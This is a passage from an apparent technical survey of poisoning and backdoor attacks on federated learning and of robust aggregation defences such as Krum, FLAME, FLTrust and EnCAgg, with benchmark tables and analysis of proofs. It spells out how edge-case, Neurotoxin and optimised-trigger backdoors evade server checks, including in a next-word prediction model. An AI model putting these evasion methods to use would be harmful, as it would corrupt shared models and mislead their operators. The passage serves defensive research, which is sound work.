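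Because S is a median, attackers who control fewer than half the clients cannot push it above the longest honest update. It also shrinks as honest updates get shorter, so the operator does not have to set a fixed bound. None of FLAME's steps depends on what the attacker wants, which may explain why it was among the better defences against BAPerturb and PoisonedFL, although it was built against backdoors.

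The first step still assumes that honest clients form the main group and that attackers' updates point in a different direction. Heterogeneous data undermine the first assumption, and careful attackers undermine the second. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, argue that detection methods generally work only when malicious models differ clearly from honest ones. They train an image generator to produce poisoned pictures already paired with the wrong label, and they aim only to make the model mistake one class for one other. They also stop training the generator early enough to keep the malicious models inconspicuous. The attack's success rate was 83.97% higher than that of earlier attacks, and the loss of ordinary accuracy was below 8.87%. An operator who tracks accuracy would notice a loss near the top of that range.

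### Edge-case backdoors

Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, so honest training could repair the model. Wang and colleagues challenged the assumption that such examples are common. Their edge-case backdoors use rare inputs, defined as those whose probability is above zero and at most some small p. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck" for CIFAR-10, and sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as "1" for digit recognition.

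In the simpler version of the attack, the malicious client trains normally on a mixture of edge cases and ordinary data, which works better than edge cases alone. In the stronger version, the client regularly pulls its model back to within a chosen distance of the global model, so the final update is short enough to pass a length check.

Wang and colleagues let one attacker take part in every tenth round. With a carefully chosen distance, the stronger version of the attack got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a rule based on the geometric median (RFA), and weak random noise. The simpler version got past norm clipping and RFA, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped it on CIFAR-10. Krum could also make the stronger attack worse, because it applies only one client's update. If it picks the attacker's, the backdoored model replaces the global one without a boost factor. When honest clients held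 half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but stayed fairly strong.

Krum rejects unfamiliar data whether or not the labels are right, so when it kept out attackers, it also kept out some honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of the ten. Multi-Krum selected them only when several took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept out both the attacker and this client, and the final model did poorly on WOW planes.

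### Neurotoxin

Operators also can't count on a backdoor fading once the attacker leaves, even though honest clients keep changing the model's parameters. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that avoids the parameters honest clients change most. Most of the length of an honest update lies in a small share of its entries, so the attacker finds the largest entries (about 1%) in the previous round's global update and trains the backdoor without changing those parameters. Honest clients are then less likely to overwrite it.

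In a next-word prediction task on Reddit comments, an ordinary backdoor's success fell below 50% 11 rounds after the attacker stopped participating, while Neurotoxin's took 67 rounds. The server clipped update norms throughout, using the smallest bound that did not slow training. With 100 clients per round, the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and Neurotoxin 154, although only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious. Adding random noise at the server shortened Neurotoxin's survival from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise hurts Neurotoxin more because the parameters it changes are otherwise almost undisturbed.

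The advantage depends on the malicious clients using the same data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, found that when each attacker had its own dataset, the attackers avoided different parameters and together changed many that honest clients use. They also criticise Zhang and colleagues for testing the backdoor on its training data.

### The FLPoison benchmark

Each of these attacks defeats a particular assumption, but several of the papers include tests of only a few defences, on tasks chosen for that paper. The FLPoison benchmark in *SoK* pairs each of 15 attacks with each of 17 defences. It tests every pair on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and heterogeneous data, under two training methods: FedSGD, which uses single gradients, and FedOpt, a variant of FedAvg. This gives 2,040 settings, and every client takes part in every round.

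Eight of the attacks are meant to lower accuracy, and the other seven are label flipping and six kinds of backdoor. The table gives each defence's mean accuracy under the first group and mean attack success rate under the second. Without an attack, mean accuracy across the defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Class in *SoK* | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
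|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | Model poisoning | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| DnC | Model poisoning | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | Model poisoning | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Norm clipping | Data poisoning | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| CRFL | Data poisoning | 68.9% | 51.4% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| FoolsGold | Data poisoning | 70.3% | No result | 47.9% | No result |
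| FLAME | Data poisoning | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

The results support Xu and Shu's doubts about specialised defences. CRFL, the only specialised defence they tested, reduced attack success on MNIST by less than one percentage point compared with plain averaging. DnC kept accuracy at 83.3% on MNIST, but more than half of the backdoor and label-flipping attempts succeeded.

Other defences worked better against attacks they were not designed for. Norm clipping, designed to stop backdoors, barely affected them on MNIST but raised accuracy under the other attacks from 62.4% to 77.9%. Krum, whose proof concerns ordinary training error, did worse than plain averaging against attacks on accuracy but reduced backdoor success from 76.7% to 29.1%. A likely reason is that researchers built several of the accuracy attacks to fool Krum, including *A Little Is Enough* and the Krum version of the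 attack by Fang and colleagues, whereas most of the backdoors came from clients that mislabelled about a third of their training images and did little to hide the effect.

*SoK* classes 11 of the 17 defences as protection against model poisoning and six as protection against data poisoning, including backdoors. On MNIST, the six had no advantage against backdoors, with a mean attack success rate of 49.9% compared with 47.7% for the 11. They did better against the accuracy attacks, with a mean accuracy of 72.3% compared with 65.3%. On CIFAR-10 they did worse, with a mean accuracy of 58.6% among those that produced results, compared with 63.2% for the other defences. A defence's intended purpose was therefore a poor guide to its performance. This is a reason to distrust specialised defences, but it also contradicts the strict claim that they work only against their own attack. *SoK* even recommends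 Krum and Multi-Krum where data poisoning is a concern, and FLAME against model poisoning.

A defence can keep the attack success rate low and still make the model less accurate than plain averaging would. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and single gradients, Krum kept the success rate at 9.4%, but the model's accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 55.0% for plain averaging. On MNIST, FoolsGold's accuracy under data poisoning averaged 49.9%, against 89.6% for plain averaging, perhaps because it also reduced the weight of honest clients.

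### Why simple attacks did well

On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered accuracy the most, to a mean of 50.3% across the defences. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it to 50.5%, and sign flipping, in which clients send the reverse of their honest update, lowered it to 54.2%. *A Little Is Enough*, a much subtler attack, lowered it to 70.1%, just below the 71.2% without an attack.

*SoK* offers several explanations. Honest updates come to resemble random draws from a normal distribution as training converges, so noise becomes harder to spot. Large disturbances also work well against defences such as FoolsGold and CRFL, which check for one specific pattern and have no robust statistic to use instead. Sophisticated attacks must be tuned for each task. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of only about 0.16 standard deviations, far below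 the shifts in its original experiments. Simple backdoors also did better than sophisticated ones. On CIFAR-10, putting a fixed patch on the images succeeded 74.2% of the time on average, compared with 5.1% for an attack that alternates between planting the backdoor and hiding it.

Averaging over defences also favours crude attacks. An attack that destroys the model under ten weak defences scores higher on average than one that halves accuracy under the two strongest, although the second attack would matter more to an operator using one of those two defences. The result therefore does not show that random noise is the greatest danger to a well-defended system.

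The ranking did not even hold on MNIST. There, random noise left 66.5% accuracy and was the second weakest of the eight attacks, while inner product manipulation was the strongest at 56.4%. The type of data made a larger difference still:

| Attack on MNIST, single gradients | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 88.7% | 31.6% |
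| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% |

The last three attacks hide malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, which heterogeneous data widen. Random noise does not depend on that spread. On MNIST, the overall average accuracy under Min-Sum is 57.3%, but this combines about 90% with even data and about 25% with heterogeneous data, so it represents neither case.

The defences' rankings also changed between datasets. FLTrust had the lowest attack success rate of all 17 defences on MNIST, but came eighth among the 15 with results on CIFAR-10. DnC ranked higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. FoolsGold has no CIFAR-10 results because its settings did not suit the task and the runs failed. Averages also hide the effect of data distribution on FLAME, which held attack success on MNIST to 6–12% with evenly distributed data but let it reach 30–40% with heterogeneous data.

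The number of attackers matters as well. When *SoK* raised the share of attackers from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy under the strongest attacks meant to reduce it fell by about 35% with Krum but only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Against backdoors, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated more than Krum and FLAME. An operator who chose a defence on the first result alone would have picked one of the two that were worse against backdoors.

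### Single attacks behind the averages

*SoK* averages over attacks when it compares defences, so it does not show which backdoor got past which defence. Dao and colleagues report this. Their CIFAR-10 simulation has 100 clients with heterogeneous data, ten of them malicious, and the server samples ten clients per round. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. Malicious clients send unscaled updates whenever the server selects them, except in the first column of the table, where they all attack in a single round with scaled updates.

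| Defence | Fixed patch, scaled, one round | Fixed patch | Patch split among attackers | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| FLAME | Not reported | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

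Judged by attack success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack, norm clipping stopped the scaled attack that Sun and colleagues designed it for. It did little against the same patch when the attackers spread their work over many rounds, and nothing against the edge-case backdoor. Krum dealt well with the slower attack but failed against the scaled one. Scaled updates from several attackers lie far from the honest updates but close to each other, so Krum selected one of them.

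Even Krum's effectiveness depends on the data. On FEMNIST, it reduced the fixed patch's success rate from 65.2% to 0.2%, but the edge-case backdoor succeeded more often with Krum (96.5%) than with plain averaging (91.6%). This agrees with the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that Krum can strengthen such an attack.

FLAME's results differ sharply from those in FLPoison, where it held attack success on CIFAR-10 to an average of 17.9%. Dao and colleagues found that, against the fixed patch, only 4.1% of the clients FLAME removed were malicious, and it caught 11.5% of the attackers. In rounds with at least one attacker, an average of about 1.5 of the ten sampled clients are malicious, so if clients were removed at random, about 15% of them would be malicious. These figures suggest that FLAME removed about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, and so raised the attackers' share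 of the average from about 15% to 23%. That would help explain why it did worse than no defence. The server's step size may also play a part, because Dao and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 only for methods that use one, and they found that a larger step speeds up the attack.

Differences in sampling may account for other disagreements. When attackers split a patch into pieces and each plants one, the pieces reinforce each other best if all the attackers take part together. In FLPoison they always do, and the split patch succeeded 63.3% of the time on average on CIFAR-10. With random sampling, Dao and colleagues found it weaker than the fixed patch, but it became stronger when they made the attackers take part at the same time.

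Attackers in A3FL and IBA (the last two columns) use the global model to optimise the trigger itself. None of the defences that Dao and colleagues tested kept IBA's success on CIFAR-10 below 60%. They found that its triggers worked up to 60% of the time before any malicious client sent a poisoned update, because the optimised pattern already resembled features that the model associates with the target class. Part of this attack is therefore an adversarial example rather than model poisoning, and it would remain even if the aggregation rule recovered the honest average perfectly.

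## What can be guaranteed without describing the attack

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of if it makes no assumptions about what the malicious clients send. Such proofs exist for several aggregation rules, but they still need a cap on the number of malicious clients and a limit on how much the honest clients differ. Some other defences drop one or both of these conditions and rely instead on something the server trusts, such as a small set of clean data.

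### A definition without an attacker

Krum's original guarantee applied only when honest updates agreed closely. The modern definition has no such threshold, but it lets the error grow with the disagreement. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S containing n − f of them,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖²,

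where ū is the average of the group and the sum runs over its members. The right-hand side is κ times the group's variance. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality must hold for every group that could be the honest one. The other f updates can take any value. Plain averaging fails for every κ, because a single distant update moves the average even when the honest clients agree perfectly.

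No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious, and 16 clients send 0 while 4 send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest clients could also be the four that sent 1 and twelve of those that sent 0. Their average is then 0.25 and their variance 3/16, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/16, a third of the variance.

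Allouah and colleagues proved the following values, where r is f/(n − 2f). The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | Proven κ | κ for 20 clients, 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 |
| Median of each entry, or geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
| Krum (slightly modified) | 6(1 + r) | 8.0 |
| Best conceivable rule | r | 0.33 |

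The guarantee holds only if the number of attackers stays within the cap f. A trimmed mean that drops four values at each end is safe against four attackers, but a fifth can push a value of any size into the average. With 20 clients, the median can withstand up to nine attackers. With ten, no rule works, because the server cannot identify the honest half.

### What the definition implies for training

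Suppose every honest client sends the exact gradient of its error on all its data, and the server uses a step size of 1/L, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. If g is the average honest gradient and R the server's aggregate, one step lowers the honest clients' average error by at least

(‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²) / (2L).

The model therefore improves whenever the aggregate's error is shorter than the gradient. If the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G², the squared error never exceeds κG². Adding up T rounds gives

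(1/T) · Σ ‖g(t)‖² ≤ κG² + 2LΔ/T,

where Δ is the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible one. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a more general version of this result. The second term disappears with time and the first does not.

With 20 clients and 4 attackers, the gradient's length can therefore stay at about 1.6G with a trimmed mean and 2.8G with Krum. If G were half the gradient's length at the start of training, the trimmed mean would be guaranteed to shorten the gradient by only about 18%, and Krum would not be guaranteed to shorten it at all. The best possible rule would leave about 0.6G.

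*Fixing by Mixing* also proves a version of the theorem for the single model from the round with the shortest aggregate. It bounds the squared gradient at that model by 4κG² + 4LΔ/T, but the factor of 4 on κG² is too small. Suppose there are three clients, one of them malicious, and the server uses the median, for which κ = 1. The honest clients' errors are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², so G and L are both 1 and the average gradient is θ. Training starts at θ = 2.99. The attacker sends a very low value, so the median is 1.99 and the model moves to 1. From then on, the attacker can keep the model jumping between 1 and −1, with aggregates of length 2. The first aggregate is therefore the shortest, and the server returns the untrained model. Its squared gradient is 8.9, while the theorem's bound after 100 rounds is only 4.2. A factor of 9 would be enough in the long run, so the result still holds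 up to a constant.

These theorems are consistent with the attacks that defeat Krum. In the earlier example with 50 clients, *A Little Is Enough* made Krum choose an update whose squared distance from the honest average was 0.11 times the honest variance. Even the best possible rule can err by 0.46 times the variance in that setting, so the definition allows Krum's error. That error still does harm when the gradient is small compared with the spread of the honest updates.

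### The limit set by heterogeneous data

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model with one parameter. For 16 of them the best value is 0, and for the other 4, which treat only children, it is 1. Each hospital's error is half the squared distance from its own best value. If the four are malicious and only pretend to treat children, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and four of the other 16 are malicious, the right answer is 0.25.

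The server receives the same messages from the same clients in both cases, in every round, so whatever it returns is at least 0.125 away from the right answer in one of them. The squared gradient there is at least 1/64, which is G²/12, since G², the variance between honest clients, is 3/16 in the second case. More rounds cannot help, and neither can a record of who sent what, although such a record did help in the earlier example of unusual batches. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that every algorithm has an error floor proportional to the share of malicious clients and the variance between honest ones. The later paper by Allouah and colleagues gives the floor for the squared gradient as ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G², which is exactly G²/12 here.

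In the second case, the malicious hospitals behave just like ordinary ones. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into an attack called Mimic, in which all malicious clients copy the same honest client's update. Suppose 8 honest clients send −1, 8 send +1, and 4 attackers copy one of the clients that sent +1. The average of the honest updates is 0. Plain averaging over all 20 clients returns 0.2, but the median and Krum both return +1.

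A server could spot exact copies, but removing them would not solve the problem. FoolsGold, for example, would give no weight to the copies or the honest client they came from. Attackers can also avoid exact copies by training honestly on data similar to that client's.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested Mimic on MNIST with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. In the heterogeneous version, they sorted the digits by label before dividing them among the honest clients.

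| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The mimic attack hardly hurts a plain average, because each copied update gets only its own small share of the weight. The other rules depend on a typical client, which may not exist when clients' data differ. With no attackers, on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others, the median reached 80.4% accuracy and plain averaging reached 98.8%.

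The limit G on the honest variance is itself an assumption, and it can fail in very simple problems. If one client's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. The later paper by Allouah and colleagues therefore lets the variance grow with the gradient, up to G² + B²‖g‖². No algorithm can then give any guarantee unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

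With 4 malicious clients out of 20, B² must be below 3. Each rule must also satisfy κB² < 1. With the κ proven for the trimmed mean, this means B² must be below 0.375.

An honest majority is therefore not enough when clients' data differ. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed their gradients. All four rules they tested failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with the mixing step described below. In a separate least-squares experiment, the guarantee became useless at about the same share of malicious clients, because it allowed a larger error than the untrained model's.

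The floor vanishes if G is zero, meaning one model can suit every honest client perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is realistic for very large networks, which can fit all the training data. Honest gradients then shrink together as training succeeds, leaving attackers less room to hide. Their proof also requires B² to be below a small limit, which falls as the share of malicious clients rises.

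### Bucketing and mixing

The server can make updates more alike before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the clients, divides them into groups of s, averages the updates in each group, and passes the averages to the rule. On average, this divides the variance between honest inputs by s. However, one malicious client can corrupt the average of its whole group.

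With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, s = 2 gives ten groups. In 69% of rounds the attackers land in four different groups, so 40% of the rule's inputs are bad instead of 20%. With s = 3 there are only seven groups, and attackers could control four of them. The theorem for Krum covers only cases where less than 25% of the inputs are bad after bucketing, so with 20% malicious clients it applies only at s = 1, where bucketing only shuffles the clients. The experiments in the table used s = 2, which the theorem for Krum does not cover at this share of malicious clients, but accuracy still improved.

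Bucketing also depends on chance. Similar clients sometimes land in the same group, and then the group averages differ as much as the original updates did. Allouah and colleagues argue that attackers have their best opportunity in these rounds.

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the Mimic example, each average covers 16 updates. For a client that sent +1, these are 12 updates of +1 and 4 of −1, so its value becomes 0.5. For a client that sent −1, they are 8 of each, so its value becomes 0. The median falls from 1 to 0.5, which cuts the squared error to a quarter.

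The theorem says that mixing turns a rule's κ into at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

When the malicious share is small, this removes most of the disadvantage of Krum and the median. For 20 clients and one attacker, it lowers Krum's κ from 6.3 to 3.1. But with four attackers, the formula becomes 2(κ + 1), which raises the proven value from 2.7 to 7.3 for the trimmed mean and from 8 to 18 for Krum. The bound improves for Krum and the median only if fewer than about a tenth of the clients are malicious, and it never improves for the trimmed mean.

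In practice mixing helps much more than the theorem suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained on very heterogeneous MNIST data with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and ran five attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation and Mimic. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Accuracy without attackers was 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
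|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but the loss was still about 20 points or more. These figures are based on the highest accuracy reached in 800 rounds, so an operator who stopped at a different round could do worse.

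Mimic was among the mildest of the five attacks in this test, and every rule with mixing kept at least 96% accuracy against it. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), however, reports that Mimic was often the worst attack even with bucketing or mixing. The attackers in that paper copy an unusual honest client that has many others around it, so Mimic's strength probably depends heavily on which client they copy.

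### FLTrust

The guarantees above need an honest majority because the server has no other evidence about which clients to believe. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give it some. The operator collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, typically 100 examples. For its next-word prediction model, Google had employees type on Gboard to create such data. In each round the server trains on this dataset just as a client would, which yields a reference update g₀. It then gives client i a trust score

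tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, g₀)),

rescales every update to the length of g₀, and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

F = (1/Σ tⱼ) · Σ tᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ.

An update that points more than 90 degrees away from the reference gets zero weight, and rescaling prevents clients from gaining influence by sending long updates. On heterogeneous MNIST data, the full method had an error rate of 5% to 6% under every attack tested. Without the 90-degree cut-off, the error was at least 90% under every attack, and without the rescaling it was 94% when attackers scaled up a backdoor.

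Cao and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, for most of their six datasets. FLTrust's error rate under attack was never more than four percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. On evenly divided MNIST data, it stayed at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. The root dataset alone could not have produced these results, since a model trained only on its 100 examples had an error rate of 21% on the heterogeneous data.

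Cao and colleagues also state a theorem for any number of malicious clients. According to this, the model's distance from the best one shrinks each round, up to a remaining error, by the factor

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL,

where α is the step size, μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the error, and Δ₂ reflects the small size of the root dataset. The formula cannot be right for every step size. At α = 0 the model never moves, yet the factor is below 1. The square root is the usual factor for an ordinary gradient step with α = μ/(2L²), and at that step size the last term equals μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, the factor is at least 1.099, so the bound grows every round. The theorem therefore does not show that training converges.

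The design does ensure that the aggregate never points against the reference and is never longer than it. This helps only if the reference represents the honest clients' data. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works as long as the server's root data do not differ too much from the overall training data, and their theorem assumes that the server and every client draw from the same distribution. If the server's examples came only from adult patients, an honest children's hospital could get a trust score of zero.

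Heterogeneous data also help attackers gain a larger share of the total trust. Suppose that 16 honest clients have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the reference, while 4 attackers estimate the reference well enough to reach 0.5. The attackers then hold 2.0 of the 3.6 total trust, or 56%, although they make up a fifth of the clients. They can use the rest of their updates' length to push at right angles to the reference.

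Later tests are consistent with such a weakness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *EnCAgg* that FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.6% without an attack to 56.5% under *A Little Is Enough* and 53.4% under Min-Max, with only 10% of clients malicious. Cao and colleagues had not tested these two attacks.

### EnCAgg

EnCAgg replaces clean data with clients that the server already knows to be honest. There must be at least two of them and at most half of all the honest clients. In each round the server

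1. reduces every update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most;
2. measures the distances between the known honest clients and takes a fairly small one as a radius;
3. groups updates that have enough neighbours within this radius, and keeps the group that contains the known clients or lies closest to them, along with isolated updates;
4. drops members of that group that lie more than three radii from every known honest client;
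5. uses a small neural network to place artificial points around the edge of the group, so that isolated honest updates nearby can join it when the server groups everything again;
6. averages the original updates of the clients in the final group.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 clients on CIFAR-10. Malicious clients decided separately in each round whether to attack, so the number of false updates kept changing. EnCAgg's accuracy was 81.6% without an attack, and between 80.4% and 81.9% under three attacks, with 10% or 60% of clients malicious. With 60% malicious, the accuracy of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean fell below 18%.

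These rules assume an honest majority, so we would expect them to fail when 60% of clients are malicious. A fairer comparison would be a server that averages only the clients it knows are honest. With 20 clients and 60% malicious, the server could know up to four of the eight honest ones. Zhang and colleagues did not include this baseline, although EnCAgg falls back on it when the grouping fails. It would show how much the rest of the method adds.

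The guarantee depends on the known clients staying honest and resembling the other honest clients. If an attacker took over one of them, its updates could widen the radius and help decide which group the server trusts. If all of them were general hospitals, an honest children's hospital whose updates were far from theirs might never join the trusted group.

Reducing updates to two numbers creates another weakness, because an attacker can hide harm in all the other directions. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack, built with full knowledge of the defence and the honest updates. EnCAgg still reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, where the best alternative, FLTrust, reached 76.1%. They attribute this to a conflict between staying close to honest updates in the two visible directions and doing harm in the rest. Their convergence proof covers any share of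 malicious clients, but only if the honest updates' common signal is large compared with their spread, a condition much like the one in Krum's original guarantee.

### GShield

In *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server learns what honest updates look like during an opening phase called the safe round. It compares clients' updates by cosine similarity and finds the largest dense cluster. Over several rounds it records the mean and variance of the similarity scores in this cluster and fits a normal distribution to them. Afterwards it accepts only updates whose scores fit that distribution.

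GShield assumes that no attacker is present in the opening phase, so it effectively needs a period of clean updates. Sameera and colleagues nevertheless present it as needing no clean data, no knowledge of the attackers and no assumptions about how clients' data are distributed. An attacker who takes part from the start can help shape the profile. If malicious clients with a shared goal formed the largest cluster, the server would learn to accept them and reject honest clients.

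The profile can also go out of date, because honest clients resemble one another less as training converges. In a large network of phones, most later participants would have missed the opening phase.

GShield raised accuracy on the class under attack by 43% to 65%, but its threat model covers only targeted label flipping. Label flipping leaves a visible difference in the direction of the updates. An update built like those in *A Little Is Enough* can be more similar to honest updates than honest updates are to each other, so a similarity check would miss it unless the server also rejected similarity scores that were too high.

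## Defences trained on simulated attacks

A server can also prepare for unknown attacks by running simulated federations with simulated attackers before real training begins, and learning from them how to set its defences. During real training, it keeps adjusting those defences according to how well the model is doing. The main example is *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which aims to help the server cope with attacks it never simulated. The defence's success depends largely on how far a real attack can differ from the simulated ones.

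### A game in which the server moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and picks the best response. Li and colleagues make the server the first player, because an attacker can study a defence that is already running. The server should therefore judge each defence by how it performs against the attacker's best response to it.

In the Bayesian form of the game, the server does not know the attacker's type, which covers the goal, method and settings of every malicious client, such as the trigger of a backdoor. The server has only a list of possible types and a probability for each. Suppose there are two equally likely types and the server can choose among three settings. The invented scores below show how well the server does after the attacker responds.

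| Server's setting | Attacker wants low accuracy | Attacker wants a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to attacks on accuracy | 90 | 20 |
| Suited to backdoors | 20 | 90 |
| Compromise | 60 | 60 |

The first two settings each average 55 and the compromise averages 60, so the compromise is the Bayesian solution. A server that could identify the attacker's type early in training and switch settings would score 90, but the Bayesian solution fixes the strategy in advance.

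Li and colleagues therefore change what the server optimises. Let θ be the parameters of the server's policy, the rule by which it picks its settings. Let J be its expected total reward, ξ the attacker's type and φ*(ξ) that type's best response. The Bayesian server chooses θ to maximise the average over all types of

J(θ, φ*(ξ), ξ).

The meta-Stackelberg server maximises the average of

J(θ + η · ∇J, φ*(ξ), ξ),

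where ∇J is an estimate, from the rounds observed so far, of the change in policy that would raise the reward fastest, and η is the size of the adjustment. The server is looking for a starting policy that becomes good after a small adjustment, and the attacker responds to the adjusted policy. "Meta" refers to meta-learning, which means learning a starting point from which a system can learn new tasks quickly.

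The method first appeared in a workshop paper, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), which contains most of the theory. The experiments are in a companion technical report of the same title (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023). "First-order" means that the method avoids second derivatives, which take a lot of computation to estimate. In the 2023 version, the server tuned one group of settings against attacks on accuracy and another against backdoors. The 2024 version uses a single group for both.

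### What the server controls and observes

In each round, the server's policy chooses three numbers:

- the length to which the server shortens updates;
- the share of extreme values that a trimmed mean drops;
- the strength of a defence applied to the finished model, which either limits how strongly the network's neurons can respond (NeuroClip) or removes some of them (pruning).

The third setting affects only the copy of the model that the server hands out, so it does not interfere with training. The policy's input is the last two hidden layers of the global model. The server does not know which clients are malicious.

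Adaptation can only find the best combination of these three numbers, so further learning will not help against an attack that no combination stops. PoisonedFL may be such an attack. It defeated the trimmed mean and norm clipping separately, but Li and colleagues did not test the two defences together against it.

### Pre-training against attackers that learn

Attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* follow a formula. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program trains against a simulated server and learns which updates do the most harm over the whole training run, even if they do little in the current round. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) introduced an attack of this kind that plants backdoors, and a similar attack lowers the model's accuracy.

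Li and colleagues use both as stand-ins for unknown attacks. Pre-training repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. The server samples ten attackers from its list.
2. It adjusts a copy of its policy to each one.
3. Each attacker learns to respond to the adjusted policy.
4. The server improves each copy against this stronger attacker.
5. The average of the improved copies becomes the new starting policy.

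To reduce computation, the simulation uses 10 clients instead of the 100 in the real federation. The server holds 100 real images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10, and an image generator trained on them supplies the simulated clients' data.

Li and colleagues expect a server that withstands learned attackers to withstand weaker attackers with similar goals. That would follow if the learned attackers were close to the strongest possible, but each one controls only three numbers per round, makes all its clients act alike, and reacts only to the current global model. PoisonedFL sets the size of its updates based on the previous 50 rounds, so such an attacker could not discover it.

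### Adjusting to the real attack

Real training starts with the pre-trained policy. For a tenth of the run, 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, the server records its actions and the rewards that follow, and updates the policy.

The reward should be the model's accuracy on the clients' data, but the server cannot see that data, so Li and colleagues estimate the reward from the generated images and simulated triggers. In some tests, they add images reconstructed from the clients' updates and triggers reverse-engineered from the global model. Reconstructing clients' images leaks data that federated learning is meant to protect, so they blur the images to reduce the leak.

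### What the convergence theorem covers

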